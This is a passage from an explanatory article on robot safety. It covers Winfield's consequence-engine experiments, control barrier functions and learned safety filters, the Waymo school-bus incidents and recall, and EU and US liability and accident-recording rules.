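| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs. Winfield says it had time to save one in the other runs too, but wasted that time turning from one to the other. He told Create Digital that the robot recalculated everything from scratch every half second, so it could change its decision each time.

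The fault was, in a sense, that the engine mispredicted its own robot. Each simulation had the robot carry on with the chosen move, but the real robot could abandon it half a second later. The simulator included a copy of the robot's controller but not of the engine, which kept changing the controller's options.

In their 2015 slides, Winfield and colleagues say that sticking to the first decision would be "just as bad". In this arena it would probably have been much better, because the robot had time to save one person. Their objection is stronger where the situation can change, for example if the first person stops without help. A designer could compromise by having the robot switch only when the new option is clearly better.

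The team gave the robot no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. Small accidental differences in position and timing determined which person it saved.

### Crossing a crowded corridor

Blum and colleagues had an e-puck cross a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others drove around in it. They counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. They ran 54 trials with the engine and 54 without it, using matching starting positions.

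| Average per trial | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

The engine reduced the time in danger from about 5 seconds to about 0.6, but the crossing took 61% longer. A hospital might accept that delay for a robot that carries linen, but perhaps not for one that carries blood to an operating theatre.

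This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of prediction. The robot without the engine drove straight at its goal and avoided obstacles with infrared sensors that had a range of only a few centimetres, so it could not have kept a gap of 22 centimetres. The robot with the engine received every position from the tracking system. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same positions and have the one without the engine steer away from anything closer than, say, 30 centimetres.

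The trial also measured distance rather than injuries. The infrared sensors already prevented collisions, so the experiment shows that a robot can use simulation to keep a wider gap, but not that doing so makes it hit fewer people.

### What a proof can establish

Winfield argues that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly classifies a safe action as unsafe, the robot is only more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly classifies an unsafe action as safe, the robot does what it might have done without the engine.

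The argument fails when the engine makes both mistakes at once. Suppose a robot's controller would have braked for a child, but the engine wrongly predicts that braking will cause a collision and that swerving is safe. The engine rules out braking, and the robot swerves into the child. The rule that permits deliberate bumps adds another risk, because the robot can bump into someone after wrongly predicting a fall.

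The engine itself is therefore worth checking. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote it in Java and examined it with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program rather than only some of them, as an ordinary test does.

The engine had to choose among four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four results: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the person is in a collision, or the robot is in one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The engine followed its intended priorities in every case. For example, it chose an action that it predicted would lead to the person falling into the hole only when it predicted that every other action would too.

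The proof covers how the engine chooses, given its predictions. It would hold even if every prediction were wrong.

Dennis and colleagues also tried to prove that nobody would fall into the hole in a simplified version of the rescue on a five-by-five grid, but the claim was false. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second person, who fell in with a probability of about 72%. The first person never fell. We can learn little about real e-pucks from these odds, because the robot in the grid could reach any square in a single move.

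They did prove the more limited result that any given person never fell in if the robot had registered that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

The move to the far corner looked harmless when the robot made it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine considers only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless action will leave the robot with only harmful ones.

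### Keeping a way out

A safety filter overrides any command that would leave the robot unable to avoid harm. Harm can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, if a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, the car cannot stop in time.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, name control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as the two main frameworks for such filters. A control barrier function assigns a number h to each state of the robot and its surroundings. It is zero or more while the robot can still avoid harm, and negative otherwise. The filter allows an action only if

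dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts above zero and the robot can always meet the condition, h never becomes negative.

A simple example is a robot driving in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. The gap is d, the robot's speed is v and its strongest braking is b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

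h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the gap that would remain if the robot braked as hard as possible from now on. Let u be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the stopping distance changes at a rate of vu/b, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a robot that is moving at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, with α set to 1 per second. The robot can stop in 0.25 metres.

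| Gap | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 m | 2 m | Speeding up, at no more than 2 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 1 m | Keeping the same speed |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.25 m | 0 m | Only full braking |

With α at 2, the robot could keep its speed until the gap was 0.75 metres. A larger α interferes less with the task but delays braking. The guarantee also depends on b. If the robot has worn brakes or a heavy load, the true h may be negative while the calculated h is still positive.

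If the person can move, the designer has to subtract the distance the person might cover while the robot stops. This makes h very similar to the current gap minus the protective separation distance that factories use.

### Learning what leads to a spill

h is easy to write for a robot on a straight line, but nobody has a formula for when an open bag of sweets is about to spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot learn this from camera images.

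The filter uses a world model that predicts latent states instead of images. A latent state is a set of numbers that an encoder computes from the camera images to describe the scene. People labelled recorded images in which a spill had happened. A classifier learned from these labels to compute a margin l, which is negative when there has been a spill and positive otherwise.

The software then learns a value V for each latent state z:

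V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after the action. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as safely as it can. When V is negative, a spill will follow whatever the robot does. The software learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more during this stage.

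When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. If V for that state is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this in simulation, where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one sequence, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in every trial where none did. The most cautious version of a rival method reduced the share to 22%, but left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

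They then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. To make the policy careless, they trained it on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. Each version had 15 runs, so this reduction is consistent with spills in 11 runs without the filter and 4 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 3% of such comparisons.

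The remaining spills were also smaller. The careless policy often spilled about 85% of the bag, but with the filter it spilled less than 5% in all but one of the failed runs. A careful policy dropped a single Skittle in 15 runs whether or not the filter was on, so the filter apparently didn't interfere with it.

These are good results for a hazard that nobody could write down as a formula. But the researchers designed the careless policy to fail, so its failure rate isn't representative of commercial robots. A robot that still spilled in about a quarter of its attempts would be far too dangerous to carry hot oil.

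Filters of this kind guard against the failures labeled in their training data. *AnySafe* (2025) is more flexible because people can specify the forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is in use, but the world model still has to predict that outcome correctly. The method was tested on a real arm that swept small objects across a table.

### When the world model is wrong

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues trained one simulated car's world model only on driving straight and turning left. The filter then classed a state as unsafe whenever the car needed a right turn to avoid a crash. This error would delay the car but wouldn't cause a collision.

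The problem is worse when accidents are missing from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the data did not include the robot entering a dangerous region. When a simulated sequence of actions took the robot there, the world model predicted that it would jump straight back to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction could approve the dangerous move. Developers can easily record spilled sweets, but they can't record hundreds of real injuries to children, so training data is likely to have the fewest examples of the most serious harm.

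Some filters use several trained models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the models can all make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that went 1.5 times as fast as expected on a slippery patch. The measure of disagreement stayed below its warning threshold until the car crashed.

Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras record a moment later. If the errors grow, it computes V for a wider range of states around its next prediction and uses the lowest value.

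In a test of the new filter against three rivals, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed 20 recorded misses and 20 recorded successes with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of misses. When something jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, two of the three rivals prevented few. When images reached the world model ten frames (two-thirds of a second) late, the best rival prevented half as many misses as the new filter.

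The "missed" group included only throws that had already failed, so the failure rate without a filter was 100% by design. The test is useful for comparing filters, but it can't measure how often a working robot would drop its tomato.

Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error will exceed the range that the filter considers. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks over time and is about 11 percentage points for a ten-second task. The limit holds with a probability of at least 75%. This is a weak assurance, and Cao and Bansal say that the method does not provide formal safety guarantees. The method also detects that the world model is wrong only after a prediction has failed.

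Even with better predictions, a safety filter can make mistakes because the encoder may discard details that affect safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe scene and an unsafe one can share a latent state, so the filter has to give both the same answer. If developers calibrate the filter to allow very few failures, it also rejects the safe scene. For example, a robot whose encoder couldn't distinguish a kettle of cold water from a boiling one might refuse to move either.

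### Judging predicted images

A filter trained on spills has no information about burns, but a vision-language model could check for a much wider range of harms. In this design, the world model generates a short video of what each possible action would cause. The vision-language model picks out the videos that end in injury or damage, and the robot discards the actions shown in them.

This division of labour makes sense because the models that Jindal and colleagues tested were better at recognising a danger than at predicting what an action would do, although they recognised risks less well in video. The judge also depends entirely on the world model. If the generated video shows a glass passing unharmed through the robot's elbow, there is no damage for the judge to detect.

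Developers can also use video models to test a policy before anyone buys the robot. The policy outputs a movement, the video model generates the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image as if it were real. The developers can place a child's hand next to a knife in the generated scene and count how often the policy moves the knife towards the hand. The video model's speed matters less in these tests than when a real robot needs a prediction before it can move.

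If a policy does something unsafe in such a test, the developers should repeat the scene on the real robot with a dummy hand. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a video model trained mostly on successful recordings may generate a near miss where a real knife would have cut the hand.

### How far ahead to simulate

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Blum and colleagues recorded six e-puck robots for about eight minutes and compared their movements with simulated ones. The error, as a share of the distance travelled, increased with the length of the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to the tracking system, whose coordinates were about 3 degrees off. An error of 3 degrees puts a robot about 5 centimetres from its predicted position after 1 metre, which is almost a quarter of the 22-centimetre gap. The robots were slow and moved on a flat floor, and the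 simulator had an exact copy of their software.

Simulating further ahead also makes more actions look dangerous. In a busy corridor, almost any path eventually leads to a close approach, and a robot that rejected all such paths would rarely move. Blum and colleagues therefore varied the length of the simulation between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When an action led to danger, the engine shortened the simulation by 20% and ran it again. A danger 12 seconds away would soon drop out of the forecast, but one 5 seconds away would remain.

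If the simulation is too short, though, the robot may find the hazard too late to avoid it. Winfield leaves open how a robot should set this limit. He suggests that the robot could slow down when something nearby starts to move, which would give the simulator more time to finish.

Because computing time is limited, the engine simulates each action as if the robot would continue it for the whole forecast. If the robot could choose among 30 actions every half second for 10 seconds, there would be 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. The engine leaves out almost all of them, including useful ones such as waiting for two seconds and then turning left.

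A learned value function avoids this search because the software has already done most of the computation during training. On the tomato task, the three rival filters took 17 to 18 milliseconds per step. Cao and Bansal's took about 40 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics processor, and the arm needed a command every 67 milliseconds. The drawback is that each of the three faster filters had learned only one task.

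People are much harder to simulate than e-pucks. Blum and colleagues note that simple models can describe pedestrians on a pavement or a crowd in a panic. Such models may predict the flow of a crowd quite well but still be wrong about an individual, such as someone who turns round to look at the robot.

The engine doesn't account for others planning around it, so Blum and colleagues expect two robots that use it to dodge back and forth like two people meeting on a pavement. They think random differences between the robots would probably end this.

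### Can a robot be safe without simulating itself?

Winfield argues that autonomous robots may be impossible to make safe without internal models of themselves and their surroundings. His main reason is that designers can't list every hazard in an unpredictable place, so the robot has to identify hazards when it meets them.

Factories rely on worst-case margins instead. A robot arm that stops whenever someone comes within the protective separation distance needs no simulation. Engineers can measure its stopping distance and check its scanner, which is far easier than checking a simulator. This method is better where contact is the only source of serious harm and the robot has enough room to stop safely. Winfield's claim would mean very little if a measured stopping distance counted as a model of the robot, since almost every robot would then have one.

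Safety margins are not enough to prevent some of the other harms. Keeping a robot away from people does not stop it from spilling a bag of sweets. A speed limit might help, but a robot that lifts an open bag by its closed end can spill it at any speed. A humanoid that freezes halfway through a kick may fall on the person it was trying to avoid. Preventing these harms requires predicting what the action will do.

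That connection doesn't have to be a simulation the robot runs on the spot. The barrier function in the braking example is a formula an engineer can work out in advance. The filter for the Skittles bag did nearly all its simulating during training and predicted only one step ahead while the arm was moving. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Winfield's: some robots need to predict more than their own stopping distance, but they can often do so without simulating themselves as they work.

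Winfield also says that the engine removes the need for an exhaustive hazard analysis, provided that the robot can perceive the hazard and the simulator can work out its effect. Meeting this condition requires much of the same analysis, because somebody has to make sure, for example, that glass breaks in the simulator. In the e-puck experiments, the researchers programmed the hole into the simulator themselves. They knew where it was, so a fence around it would have saved both "people" in all 33 runs.

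## People who foresee on the robot's behalf: designers, remote staff and regulators

Like Winfield's e-pucks, most working robots depend on human foresight. Before a robot goes on sale, designers try to list what could go wrong. Remote staff respond to the queries it sends while it works, and regulators can make the manufacturer correct it after something has gone wrong. Waymo's robotaxis had all three kinds of help with school buses in Austin, Texas, and still drove past stopped buses for months.

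### A risk assessment for a delivery robot

In a risk assessment, designers define what the machine is for and where it will work, then list the hazards. They estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they don't intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as a child sitting on a delivery robot.

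In the example below, severity runs from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death) and likelihood from 1 (very rare) to 4 (frequent). The scores are illustrative, and the designers have decided to act on any hazard whose severity multiplied by likelihood is above 4.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bumps someone's shin | 1 | 3 | 3 | None beyond a low speed |
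| Child climbs on and falls off | 2 | 3 | 6 | Stop when the load suddenly changes |
| Robot crosses on red and a cyclist hits it | 4 | 2 | 8 | Cross only if a separate check of the traffic also finds it safe |
| Bus brakes for the robot and passengers fall | 3 | 2 | 6 | Cross only when no driver would have to brake hard |

Each safety measure can create a new hazard, so the designers have to go through the list of hazards again. For example, a robot that stops when a child climbs on it may stop in the middle of a road.

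The last row is easy to write after the Tallinn accident. A team that had never thought about people standing in a bus would have left it out, and the scores in the other rows would not have shown that it was missing. A list of hazards can be nearly complete for a fenced factory cell, but not for a pavement.

Learned behaviour makes the likelihoods harder to estimate. Engineers can list every movement of an arm that runs a fixed program, but they have to estimate from trials how often a trained network misreads a traffic light. If a robot reads the light correctly in all of 4,000 test crossings, its true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,300, at 95% confidence. A fleet that made 100,000 crossings a day could make about 75 such mistakes a day. That limit holds only if the test streets resemble the real ones and the software stays the same. A company can install a retrained network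 overnight, which makes the old trials much weaker evidence.

### The school bus in Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The bus was picking up pupils on an undivided road, and the robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

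The robotaxi sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a prompt asking, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same. Nobody was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The robotaxi behaved correctly until a remote agent gave the wrong answer to its prompt. The wording may have contributed, because the prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and an agent who couldn't make out the lights might also have chosen it. A safer prompt would ask only about the lights and stop arms, and would include a "can't tell" option that kept the car where it was.

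The car should also weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its cameras make it 90% sure that the signals are active. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the others. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These figures are invented, but they show that one answer isn't always enough, even from a very accurate agent. A 16% chance that children are boarding is far too high when the alternative is to wait for a minute. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, provided the same thing, such as glare in the picture, didn't mislead both agents.

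### What remote staff can and can't do

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, whose office published it in the same file as a driverless-truck company's answers (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Waymo says its agents give advice when a car sends a request but never drive the car. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre in the Philippines. A complete answer takes "a matter of seconds" because a person has to look at the scene.

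At 35 mph, the limit on the Austin road, a car covers about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and nearly 80 metres in five seconds. Remote staff therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't rely on them to do so. They can help a car that has stopped and can wait.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) raises the possibility that the agent in the Austin case lacked a US driving licence or received an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines. The bus also stood still long enough for four cars to pass, so a delay of a fraction of a second in the picture should hardly have mattered.

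The report's better point concerns the companies' main safeguard, which is that the vehicles ignore dangerous advice. All seven companies that Markey questioned said theirs would, but this vehicle followed it. A car can reject dangerous advice only if it can detect the danger itself. It can refuse to follow a suggested path through a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. If it requests help because it is unsure whether a bus's lights are flashing, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

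Staffing limits this kind of help too. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, they could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or just under three per vehicle. That is probably enough on an ordinary day, since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. It might not be enough if a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

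Remote staff also get tired and hurry. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, with breaks. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and "handling time", and the second measure may encourage them to answer before they are sure. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how much a fleet's safety record depends on those interventions.

Tesla goes further than giving advice by letting its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, starting only when the car is stationary. Delay matters more when staff are driving, because they steer by a slightly outdated picture. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph the car travels 1.3 metres in that time, enough to hit someone who has just stepped in front of it. The report found no federal standard for the delay. The Office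 of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set one, along with rules on where remote staff work and what qualifications they need.

Waymo also says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over. Waymo's cars may well check for someone underneath first, but the letter doesn't mention this.

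### The recall of December 2025

When the agent answered "No" in January, Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been programmed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes wrongly identified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

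The car had already detected the bus and correctly begun to yield, but a wrong prediction led it to stop yielding, so better perception would not have helped.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall that Waymo filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already been updated. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said that no collisions had occurred.

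On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses. The district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December, but the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another case on 25 March.

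The update may have fixed the fault in the recall report without fixing the wider problem. In the January case, the car stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer, which looks like a different cause. There may also have been an older cause. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, the change in that release can't have caused them.

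Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the behaviour is bad for Waymo whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo either failed to notice it or failed to act. If it was new, the millions of miles driven on earlier software were poor evidence about the software on the road that autumn. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars, or used online bus trackers to keep away from the buses.

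Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says he is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, noting that drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars do perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met. Waymo cites "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but that figure doesn't settle the question because it could include buses that weren't stopped.

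### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which investigates whether a recall has worked. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents from its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

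NHTSA has opened a query but has not concluded that the update was inadequate. It says it still has to identify what caused the later incidents.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November, while the following year had roughly 35 school weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents from that whole year, the weekly number could have fallen to a third of its earlier level and most incidents would still have come after the update. The fleet may also have grown, which would tend to increase the number of incidents.

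Waymo's reply is encouraging but incomplete. A car receives a citation only if a camera or a witness records what it did, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo could probably work out from its own recordings how many stopped buses its cars met each month and how many they passed, which would be far more informative.

### EU machinery and liability law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, makes risk assessment a legal duty. Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a machine is designed to change its own behaviour, they must also assess any hazards from the "intended evolution" of that behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. Such changes must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer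 must keep that data for a year.

An independent body has to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions if their behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". This wording leaves room for argument about whether the rule covers a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze before sale. A frozen network doesn't evolve in use, but nobody wrote its rules by hand, so it has much the same problem with untested situations as one that keeps learning.

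The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that alerts remote staff to dangerous situations, and the machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. Waymo's remote agents, by contrast, wait until a car sends a request. Robotaxis fall under vehicle law instead, and a kitchen robot may also be outside the regulation, because many household appliances fall under other product rules.

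The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets the rules on who pays after an accident. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product. The directive covers a private person's broken vase, but not damage to the robot itself or to property used only for work, such as a city bus.

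Most people would find it very hard to prove a defect inside a neural network, and the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant has shown that the product is likely to be defective.

### US product liability

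In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

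Under the first test, someone injured by a falling humanoid might argue that the manufacturer could have given it a wheeled base or made it collapse in a controlled way. If a learned policy controlled the robot, they might argue that the manufacturer could have added a separate safety filter. They would probably need an expert to show that the filter would have stopped the movement, but they would not need to explain which part of the network produced it.

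### Is learned behaviour foreseeable?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that manufacturers of learning machines can't, in principle, predict what the machines will later do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. Engineers can inspect every number in a robot's neural network and still not know how the robot will behave in a new kitchen. Some of its behaviour may also come from data or surroundings that the manufacturer didn't choose. If manufacturers had to pay for every unforeseen harm, they might withhold robots that are safer than the people or machines those robots would replace.

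The opposing argument is that a manufacturer only has to foresee the kind of harm. The owner of an aggressive dog can predict that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Similarly, a manufacturer knows that a robot's arm may knock things over in a stranger's kitchen, even if it can't predict how the arm will move. It also chose to use a learned policy and to sell the robot for use in kitchens. The preamble to the EU directive supports this argument, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

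Much of the dispute over whether an accident was foreseeable is about how precisely to describe it. It was plainly foreseeable that a robotaxi might fail to stay stopped for a school bus, since every state has a law about stopping for school buses. It would have been much harder to guess that a robotaxi would stop for the bus, then drive on because it predicted that it was in the way. The broad description seems right for deciding who pays, because the manufacturer profits from the robot and is better placed than a bystander to test or insure it. The narrow one is more relevant to whether the engineers were careless, but it stops being an excuse after the first known case, which for Waymo was in September 2025.

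Foreseeability still matters under the EU directive. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries may restrict this defence. It should rarely help with learned behaviour, because when a network fails in a new setting, a test in that setting could usually have revealed the failure.

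### Who has to report an accident

Regulators can only correct problems they know about. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, which prompted NHTSA to investigate.

The school-bus cases involved no crash. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency opened its first investigation after a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta that had driven round a stopped bus, close to pupils who were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before. Most of the Austin cases came to light because the district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

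Other robots have patchier reporting rules, shown here for the United States.

| Robot | Main federal duty to report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | The company reports crashes to NHTSA | Dangerous driving without a crash |
| Pavement delivery robot | No equivalent; state and city rules vary | Many injuries and near misses |
| Humanoid at a workplace | The employer reports deaths and severe injuries to OSHA | Minor injuries and near misses |
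| Robot sold for the home | The company reports dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Accidents that the company never hears about or attributes to misuse |

A delivery robot that causes a bus to brake could injure several people without appearing in any national count. Injuries at humanoid robot shows are even harder to track. Most of the known injuries in China became public through parents or videos, so nobody can calculate how often such shows hurt someone.

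### Winfield's data recorder

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store the robot's sensor readings, actions and internal decisions, with the time of each entry.

Such a recorder could help identify which of the four failures led to an accident. If a household robot broke a glass, the log might show that its sensors never registered the glass, or that its model predicted the breakage but its objective gave the damage no weight. A learned policy is harder to diagnose because it has no list of reasons to store. But if the recorder keeps the camera images and the software version, investigators can rerun the network on those images, then alter the scene to see what changes its output.

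Winfield and colleagues later used a hypothetical accident to show how an investigation might work. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help but apparently didn't. Investigators could use the recorder to check whether the robot detected the fall and tried to make a call. They would also need to interview the woman's family and carers, because the recorder couldn't show whether someone had switched off the alarm function because of false alarms. Winfield's model is air accident investigation, in which an independent body looks for causes instead of blame and publishes its findings.

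A recorder in a home would also record private life, including arguments and visitors. A recorder that overwrites its data every hour unless it detects an impact would store much less, but it might lose the evidence when harm goes unnoticed, as when a stove is left on.

Access to a robot's data matters as much as recording it. The Machinery Regulation requires data for showing authorities that a machine complies with the rules, but an injured person has no automatic right to it. The mother of the girl whom a robot kicked in Xiangyang said the family had not received the robot's logs. A better recorder would not have helped them unless someone independent of the operator had the right to read its data.
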